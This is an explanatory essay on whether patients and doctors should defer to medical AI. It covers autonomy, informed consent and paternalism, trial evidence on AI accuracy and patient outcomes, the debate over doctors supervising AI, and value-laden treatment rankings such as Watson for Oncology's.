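# Should people defer to an AI system on health decisions when it gives better outcomes? Autonomy, paternalism and informed consent

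## What does it mean to defer to an AI system about one's health?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in many medical decisions. *High-reward, high-risk technologies* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025), a survey of the ethics and law of medical AI, describes systems that analyse a radiology image faster and more precisely than a person can, and systems that predict a dangerous rise in a patient's blood sugar and inject insulin to counter it. Hospitals use others to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As these systems match doctors on some tasks and outperform them on others, patients, doctors and health services have to decide whether people should simply follow an AI's advice when it gives better results than people do.

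Whether people should defer to an AI system about their health depends partly on evidence, since a good record is a reason to trust a source. But medical ethics has also come to hold that a competent adult has the right to decide what happens to her own body, even when she decides badly. These two ideas conflict most when the system's advice is very good.

A hypothetical 58-year-old bookkeeper has blood pressure and cholesterol that put her at some risk of a heart attack. She can choose whether to take a statin, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol and sometimes causes muscle aches. Her clinic uses an AI recommender, a system that takes a person's health data and recommends a test, treatment or behaviour. It recommends that she take the statin.

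### Deference, autonomy and agency

The bookkeeper defers if she takes the tablets because the AI advised it, rather than because of her own assessment of the reasons. If she reads about statins, weighs the muscle aches and concludes that the advice is sound, she follows it but does not defer. An observer would see no difference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on chatbots that display their reasoning, describes deference as relying on another because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. That perception may be wrong, so people can defer to a poor system as readily as to a good one.

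Deference also varies in strength. In the strong form that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the expert's judgment replaces a person's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers a weaker form for AI, in which a person gives the output heavy weight alongside the reasons they already have. Both views address whether the bookkeeper should believe that a statin would lower her risk, not whether she should take it. She could accept all the AI's figures and still decline the statin because she wants to avoid aching legs.

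Autonomy is self-government, or living by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the proposed conditions for autonomy into two kinds. Competency conditions require capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that a person's desires and values be her own, which on many accounts means that she can reflect on and endorse them. Few people are ideally autonomous, but most adults meet a basic standard, and that status protects them from unchecked interference for their own good.

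Agency is the capacity to choose and act so that one's choices make a difference to what happens. A person can have agency without autonomy, or autonomy without agency. A smoker who wants to quit but can't is still acting when she lights a cigarette, but her own values don't govern the act. If hospital staff will give a patient the same drug whatever she answers, her answer changes nothing, even if she knows exactly what she values and why. Usage varies, and Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, follows a common view in bioethics that treats agency as one ingredient of autonomy, alongside freedom from controlling influences.

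The bookkeeper does not automatically give up autonomy when she defers. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, points out that a person with false beliefs about her options cannot connect her values to her actions, so good information from an expert can make her choice more autonomous. For example, a man must know that a vasectomy will leave him infertile to choose one autonomously, but he can learn this from a doctor without studying how the body makes sperm. Some philosophers set a stricter test, under which a person who lives under another's command is not autonomous, even if she accepted it freely. By that test, the bookkeeper could defer once about a statin and remain autonomous, but not if she permanently handed over every health decision.

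### From "doctor knows best" to consent

Patients were long expected to defer to doctors. A character in Plato's *Laws* mocks the physician who explains things to a patient, since the sick man "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which retells the passage, dates the move away from this deference to the twentieth century.

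The landmark case on consent is *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital*, decided by the Court of Appeals of New York in 1914. Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in 1908 with a stomach disorder. A house physician later found a lump, and the visiting surgeon advised an operation. By her account, she agreed only to an examination under ether and told the staff not to operate. They removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has a "right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The only exception he stated was an emergency in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait.

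Schloendorff lost because the court held that the doctors were not the hospital's servants, so any liability was theirs. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her story. The court took it as true for the appeal only because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, so no jury had weighed the two accounts. Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, uses the hospital's archive to show that she was almost certainly telling the truth, and that hospital officials knew the facts and denied liability under a long-standing policy. Lombardo therefore treats the case as an early dispute over malpractice claims. It became famous as a statement of patients' rights later, because of one sentence in the judgment.

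That sentence also protected less than the modern idea of consent does. The LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent* explains that consent once meant only that the doctor got the patient's permission before starting. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential in research. From the 1970s, bioethicists worked out what valid consent requires in ordinary care.

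Informed consent, as they came to understand it, is voluntary permission from a competent person who knows what matters to the decision. It has five elements, which the bookkeeper's decision about the statin illustrates. She must be competent, meaning able to understand the choice and make it. Someone must disclose the relevant facts to her, such as the likely benefit, the muscle aches and the alternatives, though courts apply different tests of how much to disclose. She must understand what she is told. Her decision must be voluntary, so nobody may coerce or manipulate her into it. Finally, she must give permission, in words or by some recognised sign. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* sets out a longer list, used by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, that includes the recommendation of a plan. An AI system fits naturally at this step, because it can recommend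 a plan and leave the decision and authorisation to her.

It also matters for deference that patients can withdraw consent and, within limits, waive their right to informed consent. Earlier consent, even if repeated, does not license an intervention after a patient has changed her mind. Many patients would rather have someone else make certain decisions, and a common reply in bioethics is that informed consent is a right, not a duty. The easiest waivers to accept are those the patient can take back, such as "decide for me unless I ask to resume control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some other rights may be impossible to waive, such as the right not to enter a clinical trial that one cannot leave.

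Paternalism means bypassing a patient's consent for the patient's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only in the belief that it will do the other good. The bookkeeper's husband would meet all three if he secretly crushed a statin into her porridge because he feared for her heart. Many writers also count gentler steering as paternalism, such as arranging the options so that she is more likely to pick the healthy one.

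A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a broken bridge. If nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, stop him even if he knew. If the bookkeeper throws her tablets away because she has mistaken them for antibiotics, a soft paternalist may step in. Only a hard paternalist would step in if she knows what they are and does not want them.

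### A scale of arrangements

The same advice from an AI system, to take a statin, could come with more or less pressure on her to follow it.

1. The AI gives information. The clinic's software shows her chance of a heart attack with and without the tablets, and nothing more.
2. The AI recommends. The screen adds a line of advice: start a statin.
3. The AI's choice is the default. The pharmacy posts the tablets each month unless she declines them. She has an opt-out right, a right to leave an arrangement that applies by default.
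4. The clinic expects her doctor to follow the AI. The doctor may override it, that is, depart from its recommendation, but has to justify each override to a manager.
5. She must follow the AI, but she can leave. Her health insurer enrols her in a programme and withdraws part of her cover if she does not take the tablets. She may quit the programme and go back to ordinary care.
6. She must follow the AI and cannot leave. The programme and the penalty are the same, and there is no way to quit.

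Informed consent can survive when the AI only informs or recommends. Under the default, the bookkeeper's silence counts as permission. Defenders of such "presumed consent" hold that it respects patients as long as opting out stays easy, while critics call it a fiction. When the clinic pressures the doctor, the bookkeeper still gives her own permission, but she may hear of only one option. The insurer's penalty could make her choice involuntary. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to leave a person much worse off if she refuses than she is now, or than she ought to be. Losing health cover plausibly fits that definition, but a surcharge of a few coins a month would not.

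The last two arrangements differ only in whether a person can leave. An arrangement is mandatory when a person has no choice about entering it or following its recommendations, and non-revocable when a person who is in it cannot later leave. Neither property implies the other. For example, someone might join a programme freely and then be unable to leave it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* (2007) sets out a similar ladder for public health. It ranks what a government may do, from monitoring a problem, through information, defaults, incentives and penalties, to removing choice altogether, as in compulsory isolation for infectious disease. Policy makers need a stronger justification for each higher rung. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that this ranking treats every intervention as reducing autonomy, when some increase it. The objection applies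 to AI too. If the bookkeeper sees her own risk for the first time on the clinic's screen, she is better able to govern her life. The six arrangements are therefore best read as a scale of how much pressure they put on a person, and whether each one increases or reduces autonomy has to be argued separately.

### Who is deferring?

The bookkeeper may be the one who defers, since she knows the advice came from an AI, relies on it, and can stop. Even so, she may give up some of her agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency. In one test, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision and says she will act on the answer. The benchmark gives higher scores to assistants that leave the decision to the user, because a user who acts on the assistant's decision is less fully the source of what she does. The test was designed for brief exchanges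 about decisions such as quitting a job, so this concern applies only partly to a medical system with a tested record.

The bookkeeper's doctor may instead be the one who defers to the AI. Lange describes a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it, and who then stops using their own medical reasoning. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites studies suggesting that hurried clinicians tend to accept AI results without proper analysis. If her doctor does this, the bookkeeper may believe she is relying on the doctor's judgement when the doctor has only passed on the AI's diagnosis. She can't decide to stop trusting the AI because she doesn't know she is doing so.

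An institution can also build in deference before any patient arrives, by setting the default prescription or writing the rule about overrides. The sepsis alerts that Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss in *Autonomy by Design* are a mild case, since they prompt clinicians to act but leave the judgement to them. In stronger cases, the decision to trust the AI may have been made years earlier by a committee, and not by anyone present when the patient is treated. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* reports a fear among ethicists that medical AI, because of its reported performance, will displace clinicians as the authority in medicine and bring a new form of paternalism.

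### Three questions

People often confuse three questions when they ask whether the bookkeeper should follow the AI: whether it is prudent for her to follow it, whether she has a duty to, and whether anyone else may make her.

Prudence concerns her own good. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 people like her, ten would have a heart attack in the next decade without a statin and seven would with one. The statin then offers an expected health gain, meaning an average improvement in health with each outcome weighted by its probability. If muscle aches would not bother her much and she has no better way to judge, following the AI is prudent.

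It does not follow that she has a duty. If she doesn't take the tablets, she may be foolish without wronging anybody. A duty would need another basis, perhaps a child who depends on her or a promise to her husband.

It also doesn't follow that the insurer may compel her. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best is therefore in charge, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund grants that it makes good sense to defer to a medical expert, but says the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the expertise. The court described Schloendorff's surgeon as one of the most eminent in New York, and the advice to operate may have been excellent, but on her account of the facts the operation was still a trespass. More accurate advice would not have changed that, whether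 it came from a doctor or an AI. Compulsion could still sometimes be justified on Estlund's argument, but anyone who wants to compel the bookkeeper must add and defend a further premise, for instance that a large enough gain in health justifies overriding a refusal.

A legal power to compel her would not establish that premise. Corfmat and colleagues distinguish law, which determines whether one can do something, from ethics, which concerns whether one should. The insurer's programme might be legal and still be open to the same moral objection.

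Others may also have grounds to require something that is not prudent for the person. The state may isolate a patient with a dangerous infection to protect other people, even if she gains nothing from isolation. If the bookkeeper drove a bus, her employer could argue that she should take the statin to protect her passengers. That argument would not be paternalistic, because it does not rest on her own good.

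## Does AI give better health outcomes than people do?

The case for following an AI's health advice depends on whether people who follow it end up healthier. Researchers began testing a version of this idea long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as recovery from mental illness. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

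A more accurate prediction doesn't make anyone healthier by itself. If the clinic's AI estimates the bookkeeper's risk of a heart attack better than her doctor can, her doctor must still act on the estimate, she must take the tablets, and the tablets must prevent a heart attack she would otherwise have had. The evidence for medical AI is strongest on accuracy and weakest on patients' health. Most studies measure its accuracy on a set of cases, some measure the quality of people's decisions when they use it, and a few measure what happens to patients.

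### Accuracy on cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of doctors with OpenAI's o1 and its preview version. These are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and early examples of models that work through a problem at length before answering. On five written cases that asked what to do next for a patient, the preview version's median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors with their usual reference sources scored 34%, and doctors who could also consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%.

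The team also used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two senior doctors used the records to list the likely diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows the share of cases with an exact or very close diagnosis.

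| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse judges urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients first arrived and the least information was available. By the time they were admitted, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

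These results are impressive, but two doctors are a small sample of the profession. Everyone in the comparison also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency staff often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send them, rather than which disease they have. In a separate test on teaching cases, the preview model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss. But developers have since released much stronger models, so the study probably understates what AI can now do with a written case.

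*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of AI with doctors from 2024 to 2026, including the one by Brodeur and colleagues. The AI alone outscored the doctors in all eight. In one, Liévin and colleagues (2026) had actors play patients over several visits. Assessors rated the first visit's treatment plan as appropriate in 95% of cases for a Google model and 72% for primary care doctors. The doctors had to talk to the actors by typing, though, which is far less normal for a doctor than for a chatbot. Most of the other studies used written case descriptions, in which someone had already chosen which facts to include.

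An AI that is accurate in one place may also not be accurate in another. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an independent check of a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

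### What people do with the answer

A person who consults an accurate AI may still make a poor decision. In one trial from the same table, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors six diagnostic cases. Doctors who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, GPT-4 did help doctors. Those who had it scored 43.0%, close to the model's own 43.7%, while those without it scored 35.7%.

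Members of the public may fare worse with AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants were randomly assigned one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people without a chatbot. Chatbot users were no better than the others at deciding what to do.

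To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts. Across the whole study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but they mixed it with wrong suggestions, and users often chose badly among them. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot sent one to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

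The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions. But neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well people did with the chatbots in this study, so only a test with real users would show whether the problem remains. The problem matters less for the bookkeeper, because her clinic's AI reads her blood pressure and cholesterol from her record and doesn't depend on what she thinks to mention.

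*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI advice in everyday care in Kenya. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly chose 52 of them to use AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer was free to ignore. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

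A panel of family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This is good evidence that the tool improved what officers wrote down. There is weaker evidence that it changed what they did, since the trial found no clear difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

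The panel also looked at 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 18 of those 232 refusals justified.

But the officers also did not reliably stop bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an audit of the tool at the same clinics in 2024. Doctors who reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. The tool removed a risk from the officer's first draft in 118 visits, about the same number as those in which it gave harmful advice.

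### What happens to patients

The Kenyan trial mainly tested whether patients did better when their officer had AI. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). The mix of officers with and without AI varied between clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After that, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimated an average of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

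So the trial did not settle whether AI helped patients. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was a lot to expect. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that clear up without much treatment. Even a real improvement in reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. A trial able to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might need more than 100,000 patients. The trial also had commercial links. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, and OpenAI gave Penda free computing credits and technical advice, though it had no part in the analysis.

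A hospital trial has found that AI can save lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the trial of 15,965 patients, in which an AI read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with a high-risk reading, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. This was the only randomised trial in the review to report a reduction in deaths as its main result.

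AI clearly finds more cancers in screening, but its effect on survival is unknown. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

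In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of colonoscopies when AI highlighted suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using the AI leads to fewer cancers or deaths. Doctors using it also remove more harmless polyps.

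In one small trial, people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better when an AI program adjusted their insulin than when clinicians did. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomly assigned 32 adults to two groups. Clinicians adjusted one group's insulin as usual. The other group spoke each day to a program on a smart speaker, which asked about their blood sugar and told them what dose to take. The median patient in the speaker group reached the right dose in 15 days. In the usual-care group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 patients in the speaker group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care.

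The program followed fixed rules from published medical guidelines, however, and each patient's own clinician had approved the plan. The program adjusted the dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times in usual care, where patients saw a clinician only once or twice. The trial is a good reason to adjust insulin more often, which a computer makes easy. The trial didn't test whether an AI chooses doses better than a doctor who checks just as often.

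One trial found no benefit from an AI system that adapts insulin doses to the individual. Unsworth and colleagues compared it with an ordinary dose calculator in adults with type 1 diabetes, and blood sugar control was no better in the 33 people they analysed, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials. Participants accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses the AI recommended and 93.5% of the calculator's, so distrust may explain part of the result.

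The evidence that AI improves health is strongest for systems that do one narrow task and leave a clear next step, such as checking on a patient whose electrocardiogram looks dangerous. For chatbots that give general medical advice, the gains so far are mostly in the quality of answers and notes. It is a separate question whether any of these outcomes are the ones patients care about most.

### Would patients do better without the doctor?

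In nearly all of these trials, a person stood between the AI and the patient. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that this person may make the results worse. They think AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They think AI alone will probably do these tasks better than a doctor who supervises an AI, and they expect it to be ready for some real clinical work by 2030. If they are right, the doctor's power to overrule the AI, which most people see as a safeguard, would make care worse.

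Two of the four authors stand to gain if others accept this view. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their stake is a reason to check which studies they rely on, though not to dismiss the argument.

Much of the evidence that AI beats doctors comes from written or simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another, a Microsoft system solved roughly four times as many difficult cases as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites an insulin trial, which fits the argument poorly because a clinician had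 approved the rules that the program followed.

According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This objection is reasonable, since the models have improved quickly. They make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

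#### What happens when people supervise a better AI

The claim that supervision does harm rests largely on a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

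On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were fake, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's help. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

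A supervising doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its results if she can tell where it goes wrong, but the experiments suggest that people usually can't. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 diagnoses right. If the doctor corrects five of its ten mistakes but replaces ten right answers with wrong ones, 85 diagnoses will be correct. If she corrects the same five but replaces only two right answers, 93 will be correct.

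Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the newer type that includes chatbots, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only a small share of the results included a test of the AI alone.

Still, neither analysis shows that AI should replace doctors. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the original 106 experiments were medical, so most of the evidence may come from tasks like the hotel reviews. The losses are also measured against the AI working alone. In the experiments where the AI was better, people with its help still did much better than people without it (g = 0.74). A patient whose doctor starts using a good AI should therefore expect better decisions, even if the AI alone would have done better still.

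A person and an AI can also do separate parts of the job. Very few experiments in the original analysis tested this. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI offered advice and a person made the final decision. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the link might have other causes, but it suggests that there are options besides having a doctor supervise the AI or having no doctor at all.

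#### Distrust and lost skills

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why doctors may be bad supervisors. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics' account of the essay, roughly 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The Kenyan officers who rejected good red alerts fit this description, although a busy officer may ignore an alert without distrusting it.

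People also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and one in which its errors misled even doctors with training in AI. This weakens the case for supervision too, because a supervisor who accepts bad advice and rejects good advice is a poor safeguard. But it makes the AI's error rate more important, since nobody would catch the mistakes of an AI working alone.

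The other reason is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After AI use became routine, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. A fall of six percentage points would be serious for patients. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

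A later study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. The last figure was not significantly different from the first. Experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout. Because the doctors typically did only 100 to 300 colonoscopies each with AI, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer afterwards, the study can't rule out that skills fade over years of use.

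If doctors lose the ability to check an AI, their supervision is worth less, as Emanuel and colleagues argue. But the risk of deskilling is also a reason to keep doctors in practice, because without their skills a health service has no backup when the AI fails.

#### The replies

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposes replacing them with AI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, responds to the essay by asking, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" He thinks not, and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. The association's new AI framework lists human connection and clinical judgement among a doctor's lasting responsibilities.

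Patients may well value those things, but Whyte's reply doesn't address whether supervision makes diagnoses more accurate. The chest pain example doesn't settle the dispute either, because Emanuel and colleagues confine their claim to mental tasks and accept that people will still have to carry out procedures. The association also has its own interest in the dispute, since its members' work is at stake.

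The physician Sumant Ranji raises a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Ranji argues that most of the evidence for AI is about processes, such as choosing the right test or following a guideline, rather than patients' health. In decades of efforts to improve hospitals, managers often measured whether staff had followed a recommended process and assumed that patients would benefit, but some of those processes turned out to have little effect on health. Ranji's main example for AI is the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but the rate of treatment failure did not.

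Ranji is right that better answers on cases do not establish better care, but the Kenyan trial supports this point less than it appears to. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues could argue that it supports their side, since the officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts. But the trial did not test whether patients would have been healthier if the officers had followed all of them, and the AI's advice was sometimes unsafe.

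The essay therefore makes a good case that a doctor's supervision can lower the accuracy of a better AI, but a much weaker case that patients would be healthier without that supervision. To find out whether they would, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to an AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with an AI, and follow them long enough to count deaths and complications. Such a trial would be hard to run now because rules on payment and legal liability are based on a clinician being in charge. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that these rules limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients.

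## Better by whose measure?

A trial that counted deaths and complications could show whether patients live longer with an AI alone than with a doctor, but not that the AI's advice is better for each of them, because people care about more than how long they live. Ranking treatments requires a measure of success, and choosing that measure is partly a decision about what matters.

Suppose a man with cancer has two options, again with invented figures. Treatment A would give him six more years of life but leave his hands permanently numb. Treatment B would give him five more years without the numbness. An AI system built to maximise survival recommends A. Even if its forecasts are accurate, whether A is better for him depends on how much he would mind the numbness.

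Health economists compare such trade-offs using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a weight from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). If the man gives a year with numb hands a weight of q, his six years with treatment A are worth 6q QALYs, while his five years in full health with treatment B are worth 5. A is better for him only if q is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. The AI's choice of A is therefore right if he would barely notice the numbness and puts q at 0.95, which makes A worth 5.7 QALYs, but wrong if he is a pianist and puts q at 0.7, which makes it worth 4.2.

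His doctor could estimate q by asking how many healthy years he would accept in place of ten years with numb hands. If he says seven, q is 0.7.

An AI that maximised QALYs instead of survival would serve him better, but only if it used his own quality weight. Health services usually take their weights from surveys. If the average q were 0.9, the AI would recommend A to everyone, including the pianist. The calculation also treats every year of the same quality as equally valuable. A man who badly wants to see his granddaughter finish school in five and a half years might choose A however much he would hate the numbness.

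A decision is preference-sensitive when the best option depends on what the patient values as well as on medical facts. An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram gives examples, such as whether to operate on a painful knee now or try months of physical therapy first. The medical differences between such options are often small or uncertain, so the patient's tolerance for risk and willingness to go through recovery matter a lot. Other decisions are hardly preference-sensitive, because almost everyone would choose the same option, as with antibiotics for bacterial meningitis. The bookkeeper's statin falls in between. On the earlier invented figures, it would prevent a heart attack in three people out of 100, and the other 97 would take the tablets without that benefit. Someone who dreads muscle aches could reasonably decline the statin.

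### Watson for Oncology

The best-known argument about values in medical AI concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It used details from a patient's record, such as age and cancer stage, to give the doctor a list of treatments marked as recommended, possible or inadvisable. It ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer returning.

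McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes two complaints about this list. The ranking was based on the general aim of extending life, although some patients with a terminal illness would choose comfort over more chemotherapy. The system also gave no sign that the ranking involved a value judgement, so doctors and patients might think it was simply the right answer. McDougall fears that medicine, having moved away from "doctor knows best", could slide into "computer knows best".

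Disease-free survival differs from length of life, since a treatment can delay a cancer's return without helping the patient live longer. A doctor who saw only the colours could easily miss which measure they were based on.

McDougall thinks it is too late for the doctor and patient to discuss the patient's values once they have the list, because the patient is then reacting to a ranking built on someone else's priorities. McDougall instead proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's own goals. Such a system could even improve on ordinary care by prompting doctors and patients to discuss what the patient wants, since doctors often fail to ask.

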